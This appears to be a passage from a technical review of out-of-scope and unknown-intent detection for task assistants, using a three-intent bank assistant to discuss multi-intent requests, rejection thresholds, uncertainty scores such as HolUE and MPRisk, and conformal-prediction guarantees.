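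Den Hengst and colleagues call ambiguity and out-of-scope detection separate challenges, but they also propose treating a request with too many remaining intents as out of scope. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues instead took an empty set as the sign of novelty. This wouldn't work in the more adaptive version den Hengst and colleagues describe, because at least one intent always remains.

Large language models have the opposite weakness and often answer when they should ask. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) observes that the models often commit to one interpretation without mentioning the others. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used 575 ambiguous questions, concludes that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification. A chatbot can sometimes answer every interpretation in one long reply, but a bank's assistant can't block a card just because the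 customer might have meant that.

### Several requests in one

OpenMax has a similar problem with photographs. Bendale and Boult noticed that it often rejected ImageNet pictures that the network had misclassified, especially pictures with several objects. One picture shows a jeep and an agama, a kind of lizard. Its label is "agama", but it was too far from the agama mean for OpenMax, and the highest-scoring class was "jeep" at 0.26. When they cropped the picture, OpenMax accepted one part as a jeep with a probability of 0.32 and the other as an agama with 0.21. Both classes were known, and only the combination was unusual, as with "block my card and send the money to my wife".

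When one of the objects is unknown, the opposite risk is that a familiar object will hide the new one, as Dietterich and Guyer predicted. *OpenSlot* (Yin, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for this case. The detector represents a picture as a set of vectors called slots, each tending to capture one kind of object. It filters out slots that capture only background, then classifies and scores the rest separately, so that a known object can't raise the score of an unknown one.

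Ouyang, Wu and colleagues adapted the idea to requests in *Towards Multi-label Unknown Intent Detection* (2022). They cite a finding that 52% of the utterances in an internal Amazon dataset had several intents. They call an utterance "pure" if all its intents are unknown and "mixed" if some are known. Their method, AIK, estimates the number of intents in an utterance and checks whether it can find that many known ones:

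1. A small network on top of BERT predicts the number of intents, r.
2. For each known intent, the model builds a separate vector from the words most relevant to that intent.
3. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from each vector to the centre of its intent.
4. It scores the utterance by the r-th smallest distance and rejects the utterance if that distance is too large.

Suppose the distances for "block my card and order one for my son" are 1 for "block card" and 30 and 40 for the other two intents. A method that uses only the smallest distance accepts the request. AIK counts two intents, finds that the second-smallest distance is 30 and rejects the request. For "block my card and send the money to my wife", the distances might be 1, 2 and 40, so AIK accepts the request.

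Ouyang and colleagues report that AIK "reduces FPR95 by 12.25%" on MultiWOZ 2.3, a collection of dialogues about hotels, trains and similar services. Like Arora and colleagues' FAR95, FPR95 measures the share of supported utterances that the detector wrongly flags. It fell by 12.25 percentage points, from 43.99% with the best earlier method to 31.74%, a relative reduction of about 28%. On MixSNIPS, which combines voice-assistant requests into single utterances, FPR95 fell from 30.73% to 15.44%.

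However, the main result on MultiWOZ is weak evidence for counting, because on average only 64 of the 2,418 test utterances with unknown intents were mixed. The AUROC results for each type separate the effect of counting from that of the intent-specific vectors.

| Detector | MixSNIPS, pure | MixSNIPS, mixed | MultiWOZ, pure | MultiWOZ, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output of a yes-or-no classifier | 0.925 | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.793 |
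| AIK without counting | 0.970 | 0.824 | 0.929 | 0.859 |
| AIK | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.862 |
| AIK with the true number of intents | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.945 |

Counting made a large difference on MixSNIPS and almost none on MultiWOZ, where the predicted count was right for only 54% of the utterances with unknown intents. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that MixSNIPS is easier because its artificially joined sentences contain clues such as the word "and". The last row suggests that counting works if the count is accurate.

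Researchers also disagree about whether an input that mixes known and unknown labels counts as unknown. Ouyang and colleagues treat an utterance as unknown if any of its intents is unknown. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, count a picture as unknown only if it contains no known label. Their score adds up ln(1 + exp(z)) over the labels, so several strong labels make an input look more familiar. Logits of (−5, 3, −5) give a score of 3.06, and logits of (−5, 3, 3) give 6.10. On the photographs of MS-COCO, this score had an FPR95 of 33.5%, compared with 43.5% for the maximum logit. But if weather is an unknown intent, "block my card" and "block my card and tell me the weather" could both have logits of (−5, 3, −5), and both would then get the same score and be accepted.

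Neither convention suits the bank, which should block the card and decline the weather question. Some evaluations avoid the issue by removing such inputs. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) starts with a dataset in which an utterance can have several intents. It then merges intents that occur together and labels rare ones out of scope, so that each utterance has one label.

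### New combinations of familiar parts

Semantic parsers translate sentences into formal commands, so researchers can test new combinations systematically. Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, used SCAN, an artificial dataset in which "jump twice" becomes a sequence of two jumps. In one test, the training data contained "jump" only by itself and other verbs in combinations such as "run twice", and the parser then had to handle "jump" in combinations. The researchers trained small transformers and recurrent networks from scratch. To detect new combinations, they averaged the entropy of the output across the steps of the command, which required no unfamiliar examples in training.

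| New material in the test | Transformer's accuracy | AUROC, one transformer | AUROC, three transformers and three recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in combinations | 0.4% | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| "Turn left" in combinations | 90.0% | 0.867 | 0.971 |
| Longer commands | 0.0% | 0.798 | 0.973 |
| Recombined phrases in SCAN | 1.7% | 0.881 | 0.995 |
| Recombined phrases in CFQ, a set of database questions | 17.0% | 0.929 | 0.967 |

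Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was close to 100%, but the parsers failed on most new combinations. These failures could usually be detected from the parsers' uncertainty. The exception was a single transformer on longer commands, where it tended to produce outputs that were too short. Combining two kinds of network helped because each was better at detecting different changes.

These results are encouraging for detecting a parser's mistakes, but they don't address whether the bank offers the service a customer requests. Every SCAN sentence has a correct command, including combinations new to the parser. On the "turn left" test, the transformer was right 90% of the time, but the detector still flagged most of the new sentences, so rejecting them would have discarded mostly correct answers. A parser could also confidently translate "can my son get a card" into a well-formed command to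 issue a card, even if the bank doesn't offer cards to children.

*Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition* (2022) classifies each property of an image separately, so it can label one property known and another unknown. Applied to requests, this could help with "can my son get a card", where the object is known but the action is new. It would not help with "block the transfer to my wife", because "block" and "transfer" are each known from a different intent, but no intent covers cancelling a payment. The method assumes that an image's properties are independent, but whether a bank can carry out an action depends on what the action applies to.

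### Is "unknown" a property of the request?

A request is familiar if it resembles the training data and supported if the assistant can handle it. The two often go together, which is why rejecting requests by their distance from the training data works at all. But "yo my plastic's vanished" is unfamiliar and supported, while "unblock my card" is familiar and unsupported.

Image recognition has less of this problem. A developer chooses which animals to include, but that choice doesn't make a raccoon a dog. By contrast, a bank can make "can my son get a card" a supported request by launching a new service.

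Work on assistants that take actions increasingly defines the unknown this way. *ReIn* (2026) separates ambiguous requests from unsupported ones and divides the latter into unsupported domains, unsupported actions and unsupported parameters of supported actions. For the bank, examples might be a question about the weather, a request for a card for a son, and a transfer in a currency it doesn't handle. The last is the hardest for an intent classifier, because "send my wife 200 dollars" belongs to the intent "transfer money" and should fall inside its boundary. The assistant can find the problem only by checking the currency.

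A similar problem arises in systems that turn questions into database queries. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of ambiguous question from four kinds that the database can't answer because it lacks the relevant data. For example, an ordinary question about customers' ages has no answer if the database doesn't store ages. Leading systems struggled with both ambiguous and unanswerable questions. *Query Carefully* (2025) also had difficulty detecting unanswerable questions that involve missing values or ambiguous columns.

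*Intent Engine* (2026) combines a language model with ordinary software for this purpose. It manages computing services. The language model extracts the requirements from a user's request, and fixed rules check them against a list of supported ones. A user can ask it to deploy a service with the lowest carbon footprint, for example, but carbon footprint isn't on the list. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, it rejected 93.9% of conflicting requests and was more reliable across the types of invalid request than prompting alone. However, its tests count rejecting an ambiguous request as a success, though a customer who says their card "isn't working" would be better served by a clarifying question.

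### How far the theory can be repaired

Most of the theory can still apply when a request has more than one label. Open space risk already applies to one class at a time, so a developer can compute it separately for each intent and let the regions overlap. *Multi-Label Open Set Recognition* (Wang, Hang and Zhang, 2024) restates Scheirer's objective, the sum of open space risk and empirical risk, for sets of labels. *Multi-label Open-set Audio Classification* (2023) lets a recording have any number of known labels plus a label for the presence of an unknown sound. With this kind of output, "Block my card and tell me the weather" would get "block card" and "unknown" if the system had no weather intent.

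An assistant can also accept or reject each part of a request separately. A joined request may lie far from every training example even when each half lies close to one. Similarly, OpenMax accepted both crops of the picture with the lizard and the jeep. If the assistant splits the request first, it can apply bounded regions or Weibull curves to each part without changing either method. This handles double requests without examples of the 11,175 possible pairs among 150 intents.

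The repair is weaker when an input has unknown labels alongside known ones and the two can't be cleanly separated. Limiting the size of the known regions doesn't detect the unknown labels, because the input can lie well inside a known region and still contain something new. Wang, Rui and Zhang (2026), in *Classifier-induced Reciprocal Points for Multi-label Open-set Recognition*, give each label a bounded region by representing what lies outside the label and limiting how far its examples can be from that representation. On seven datasets, their AUROC for detecting unknown labels was between 0.56 and 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the five methods they compared, theirs and its predecessor did best on most of the datasets.

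Overlapping labels also don't resolve ambiguity. The labels "block card" and "transfer money" could mean that the customer wants both or that the assistant can't tell which one the customer wants. To distinguish these cases, the classifier would have to output a list of alternatives, each a set of intents. With 150 intents there are about 10^45 possible sets, so a classifier could not learn a region for each and would have to build them from parts.

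Splitting a request works only if its parts are independent. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) gives the example of a driver who asks a car to lower one window, raise another and turn on the wipers. The system can split this request and handle the parts in parallel. A command to turn on the air conditioning if the temperature exceeds 28 degrees can't simply be split, because one part depends on the other. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes requests in which the assistant must work out what the second intent refers to before it can carry out the first.

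Even when an assistant correctly splits a request into parts, it may not handle all of them. In a test from *HoosierHelp* (2026), which evaluates language-model agents that help people find social services, a cooperative user asked for help with public safety and food. The agent mentioned both needs in its reply but never searched for food assistance.

The request "Block my card unless the payment to my wife has gone through" combines these difficulties. Blocking a card is supported, and a payment to the customer's wife resembles a supported transfer, so neither part looks unknown. But the assistant can't follow the instruction without checking whether the payment has gone through, and none of its three intents does that.

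## Choosing a rejection threshold without examples of the unknown

Whatever score a method uses, the developer has to decide how poor a fit must be before the assistant rejects a request. The developer can use examples of supported requests to estimate how many of them a given threshold would reject, but not how many unsupported requests it would accept or how many unsupported requests users will send. Published methods have obtained this information in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

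### Where published thresholds came from

The early Weibull methods, W-SVM and PI-SVM, need the user to set a threshold. Fei and Liu set it to the share of test classes that were missing from training. They also tried a threshold based on openness, which did worse. When no class was missing, they set the threshold to 0, so the classifiers never rejected anything. For a fair comparison, they also lowered their own classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0 in that setting. They call the need for such prior knowledge a weakness of W-SVM and PI-SVM.

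An assistant's developer can't calculate openness or the share of missing classes, because unsupported requests have no fixed number of classes. Both numbers depend on how finely testers sort those requests. For the three-intent bank assistant, the share of missing classes is 0.25 if testers treat all unsupported requests as one class and 0.91 if they sort them into 30 topics. As the list of topics grows, both numbers approach 1, and a threshold of 1 would reject nearly every request.

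Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax on open-set images. They write that an absolute threshold is difficult to set because it "depends on the unknown unknowns", and they describe the tuning as a basic adjustment of sensitivity, since nobody can test every possible unknown. The softmax baseline apparently had an even more favorable threshold, the one that worked best on the test images.

Studies of intent classification usually don't allow tuning on unknown intents. Zhang and colleagues remove the unknown intents from the validation data as well as the training data, and they point out that open-set recognition in vision allows tuning on unknown classes. They ran the older methods with fixed settings: a threshold of 0.5 for softmax confidence, a tail of 20 examples for OpenMax, and three standard deviations for DOC's Gaussian thresholds. The tail of 20 came from Bendale and Boult's ImageNet experiments.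 OpenMax was therefore tuned for the image test but not for the text tests, so its weaker results on text don't show how much harder text is.

In the intent tests, the number of known classes also determines the share of unknown requests. When a quarter of BANKING's intents are known, about 75% of the test requests are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would be about 75% accurate. In this setting, a detector that applies a one-class SVM to Mahalanobis distances was 77% accurate, compared with 42% for softmax confidence. When three quarters of the intents were known, the SVM detector was 65% accurate and softmax confidence was 77% accurate.

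### When few requests are out of scope

Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, so the threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests also accepts 20% of out-of-scope ones. If 100 of 1,000 requests are out of scope, the detector rejects 80 of them and 45 of the 900 supported ones, so 64% of its rejections are right. If 20 are out of scope, it rejects 16 of them and 49 supported ones, so about 25% of its rejections are right. At this threshold, most rejections are wrong when fewer than about 6% of requests are out of scope.

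Even a detector with an FPR95 of 0, which would reject all 20 out-of-scope requests, would also reject 49 supported ones, so only 29% of its rejections would be correct. The threshold has to change. AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it stays the same however rare unknown requests are.

The next table assumes that the scores of supported and out-of-scope requests follow normal distributions with equal spread. An FPR95 of 20% then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96, which would look excellent in a paper.

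| Supported requests accepted | Out-of-scope requests rejected | Rejections that are right, 100 in 1,000 out of scope | Rejections that are right, 20 in 1,000 out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 64% | 25% |
| 99% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 27% | 97% | 85% |

The best row depends on how many requests are out of scope and how harmful each kind of mistake is. With 100 out-of-scope requests, the 95% threshold prevents 80 wrong acceptances but causes 45 wrong rejections. With 20, it prevents 16 and causes 49, which is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is more than about three times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Larson and colleagues consider wrong acceptance the more serious mistake. It seems more than three times as harmful when it leads to an unwanted money transfer, but it may not be when it leads to an irrelevant answer.

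The F1 score of the unknown class, unlike AUROC, depends on the share of unknown requests. At the 95% threshold, the same detector has an F1 score of 0.71 with 100 out-of-scope requests and 0.38 with 20. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Larson's data, about 41% to 80% of the test requests are unknown, so the F1 scores they report would probably be lower for an assistant that receives few unsupported requests.

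A bank can estimate the minimum share of its requests that are unsupported without labeling any. If the threshold rejects 5% of supported requests, it can cause at most 50 wrong rejections per 1,000 requests. If the assistant rejects 125 of 1,000 requests, at least 75 of those must be unsupported, but if it rejects 65, as few as 15 may be. This assumes that the threshold rejects real customers' supported requests as rarely as it rejected the test requests, and slang or typing errors could easily raise that rate.

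### Estimating which decisions are wrong

Two papers from 2026 leave the classifier's decisions unchanged and estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong, so that a person can check the doubtful ones. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, April 2026) adapts HolUE, a method from face recognition. The underlying classifier compares a text's vector with one vector per class and rejects the text if the highest cosine similarity is below a threshold. It can err by accepting an unknown text, rejecting a known one, or giving a known one the wrong label.

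The model represents a text as a probability distribution over directions instead of a single vector. It uses a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a normal distribution on a sphere. A network on top of a BERT encoder predicts the distribution's centre and concentration, and vague or noisy texts should get a wide distribution. Each known class has a distribution of the same type around its own vector, while unknown classes are spread evenly over the sphere. The unknown has a prior probability β, and the rest is divided equally among the known classes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each known class and of the unknown, given the text.

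HolUE uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far these probabilities have moved from their starting values. One part of the divergence comes from the known classes and the other from the unknown. A small network combines the two parts. It is trained on the system's errors on validation data, which include unknown texts.

Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev criticized that measure in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (September 2026), because a large change in the probabilities doesn't mean the decision is right. Suppose the bank's three intents and "unknown" start out equally likely. One request ends with 0.5 for "block card" and 0.5 for "report lost card", and another with 0.55 for "block card" and 0.15 for each of the other three options. The divergence is 0.69 for the first request and 0.20 for the second, so the first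 looks more certain. But choosing "block card" is wrong 50% of the time for the first request and 45% of the time for the second.

Their replacement, MPRisk, keeps the probability model and scores the possible errors directly. The first three terms cover an accepted text that is unknown, an accepted text that belongs to another known class, and a rejected text that belongs to a known class. A fourth term raises the score of rejected texts whose distribution is wide. It is meant for cases like "yo my plastic's vanished", which might land so far from every intent that the model is almost certain it is unknown. The final score is a weighted sum of the four terms, with weights tuned on validation errors.

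Both papers test this on Larson's intents, on three collections of questions, news and encyclopedia articles sorted by topic, and on a test of authorship. They measure how well a score orders decisions by removing the most doubtful ones first and tracking F1 on the rest. The result, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. The table gives the September results. In each column, the system's threshold accepts the stated share of unknown texts. Setting such a threshold requires unknown examples too.

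| Score | Larson's intents, 10% accepted | Larson's intents, 50% accepted | Yahoo questions, 10% accepted | DBpedia articles, 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold | 0.15 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.39 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| HolUE | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| MPRisk with equal weights | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| MPRisk with tuned weights | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

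With equal weights, the three error terms sum to the model's estimate of the probability that its decision is wrong, which is the quantity Chow's rule uses. On Larson's intents, this estimate ranked decisions far worse than softmax confidence with a tuned temperature did. Tuning raised MPRisk from 0.14 to 0.71, so most of its success there comes from tuning on examples of the system's errors, and only a little from the probability model.

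The comparison between HolUE and MPRisk is less settled than it looks in the table. On DBpedia, HolUE scored 0.85 in April and 0.52 in September, while MPRisk scored 0.72. On Larson's intents, HolUE's April score of 0.73 is slightly above MPRisk's. Erlygin and colleagues say they kept the same encoders, thresholds and protocols, so the results probably vary a good deal between training runs.

Tuning also makes the score depend on the mix of errors in the validation data. On the Yahoo questions, nearly all errors were wrong rejections. The tuned MPRisk detected those with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC for wrong acceptances was 0.20, much worse than guessing. If a bank tuned it before launch on data with few unsupported requests, and a new product later brought in many such requests, the bank could end up checking the wrong decisions.

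The estimated probabilities are also unreliable on text. After a further calibration step on validation data, the average gap between MPRisk's predicted and actual error rates was 0.02 on one collection of faces, but 0.25 on Larson's intents and 0.42 on DBpedia. The model also sets β to 0.5, which assumes that half of all texts are unknown. If the true share is 2%, a request that the model rates as 50% likely to be unknown should be rated 2% instead. Changing β wouldn't affect how requests rank by that probability, but it would affect which ones the bank rejects if it uses a fixed cutoff.

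### Guarantees when unknown classes appear

Selective classification, the modern form of the reject option, rejects uncertain inputs and can guarantee mathematically that errors among the accepted ones stay below a chosen level. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that the classical version targets only errors on inputs from the training distribution. Its guarantee therefore does not remove the need for unknown examples. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) studies classifiers that receive a mixture of inputs from the training distribution and inputs with new labels.

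Mixing out-of-scope requests with supported ones breaks the guarantee. Suppose the bank sets a threshold at which the assistant accepts 95% of supported requests and mislabels 2% of those it accepts. If 100 of 1,000 requests are out of scope and the FPR95 is 20%, the assistant accepts 855 supported requests, mislabels 17 of them, and also accepts 20 out-of-scope requests. The error rate among accepted requests is 4.2%. In the worst case, it accepts all 100 and the error rate is 12.3%. A bank that knows an upper limit on its share of out-of-scope requests can calculate this worst case, but supported examples alone don't provide that limit.

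Conformal prediction has the same gap. It rules out unlikely intents and guarantees that the remaining ones include the true intent with a chosen probability, say 95%. This guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and new requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the calibration examples are all supported requests and 10% of real requests are out of scope, the guarantee covers only the other 90%, so the remaining intents include the true one for about 85.5% of all requests.

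Den Hengst and colleagues reject a request if too many intents remain, and their results show that the coverage guarantee helps little with rejection. With 99% coverage and a limit of seven intents, the F1 score for detecting out-of-scope requests on Larson's data was 0.07, although the AUROC was 0.88. When they used out-of-scope examples to choose both settings, the values became 99.5% and six intents, and F1 rose to 0.91. The tuned settings would also lead the assistant to ask more and longer clarifying questions.

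Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that when new labels can appear, the coverage of conformal prediction can fall below its target by at most the probability of a new label, and can never exceed one minus that probability. In their example, half of the new inputs have labels that are absent from the 100 labeled inputs, so a method with a 90% coverage target reaches at most 50%. The probability that an input has a known label that the prediction set omits still stays within the allowed error.

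Their remedy adds to the set a "joker" that stands for every label not seen so far. To decide when to include it, they use I. J. Good's 1953 estimate of the chance of finding a new species, which is the share of observations whose species has appeared exactly once. If a bank labels 1,000 real requests by what the customer wanted and 40 of the labels occur only once, about 4% of new requests should have new labels.

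The test for a new label computes

p = (1 + number of labels seen once) / (n + 1),

which is 41/1,001, or 0.041, in this example. The method includes the joker if p is above the error rate that the developer allows for missing new labels. With an allowed rate of 2%, every set would contain the joker, which is safe but useless. A refined version therefore counts only those one-off requests that look at least as much like the common requests as the new one does. If there are four of these, p is 0.005 and the method drops the joker.

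The guarantee holds for any classifier, but it averages over all requests. If only 2% of requests have new labels, a method that never included the joker would also miss new labels on at most 2% of requests. "Unblock my card" looks like a common request, so the refined test would drop the joker for it.

The method also needs labeled requests from real use, including unsupported ones. A sample that contains only supported requests isn't exchangeable with what customers send, and last year's sample stops being exchangeable once the bank launches a new product. The count of one-off labels depends on how finely the staff label the unsupported requests. If they label them all "other", that label is no longer new, and the estimated chance of a new label falls to almost zero. Xie and colleagues treat labels as given, which works for the celebrity faces in one of their experiments because each label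 is a person. For requests, someone has to decide whether asking for a card for a son and asking for a second card for oneself should share a label.
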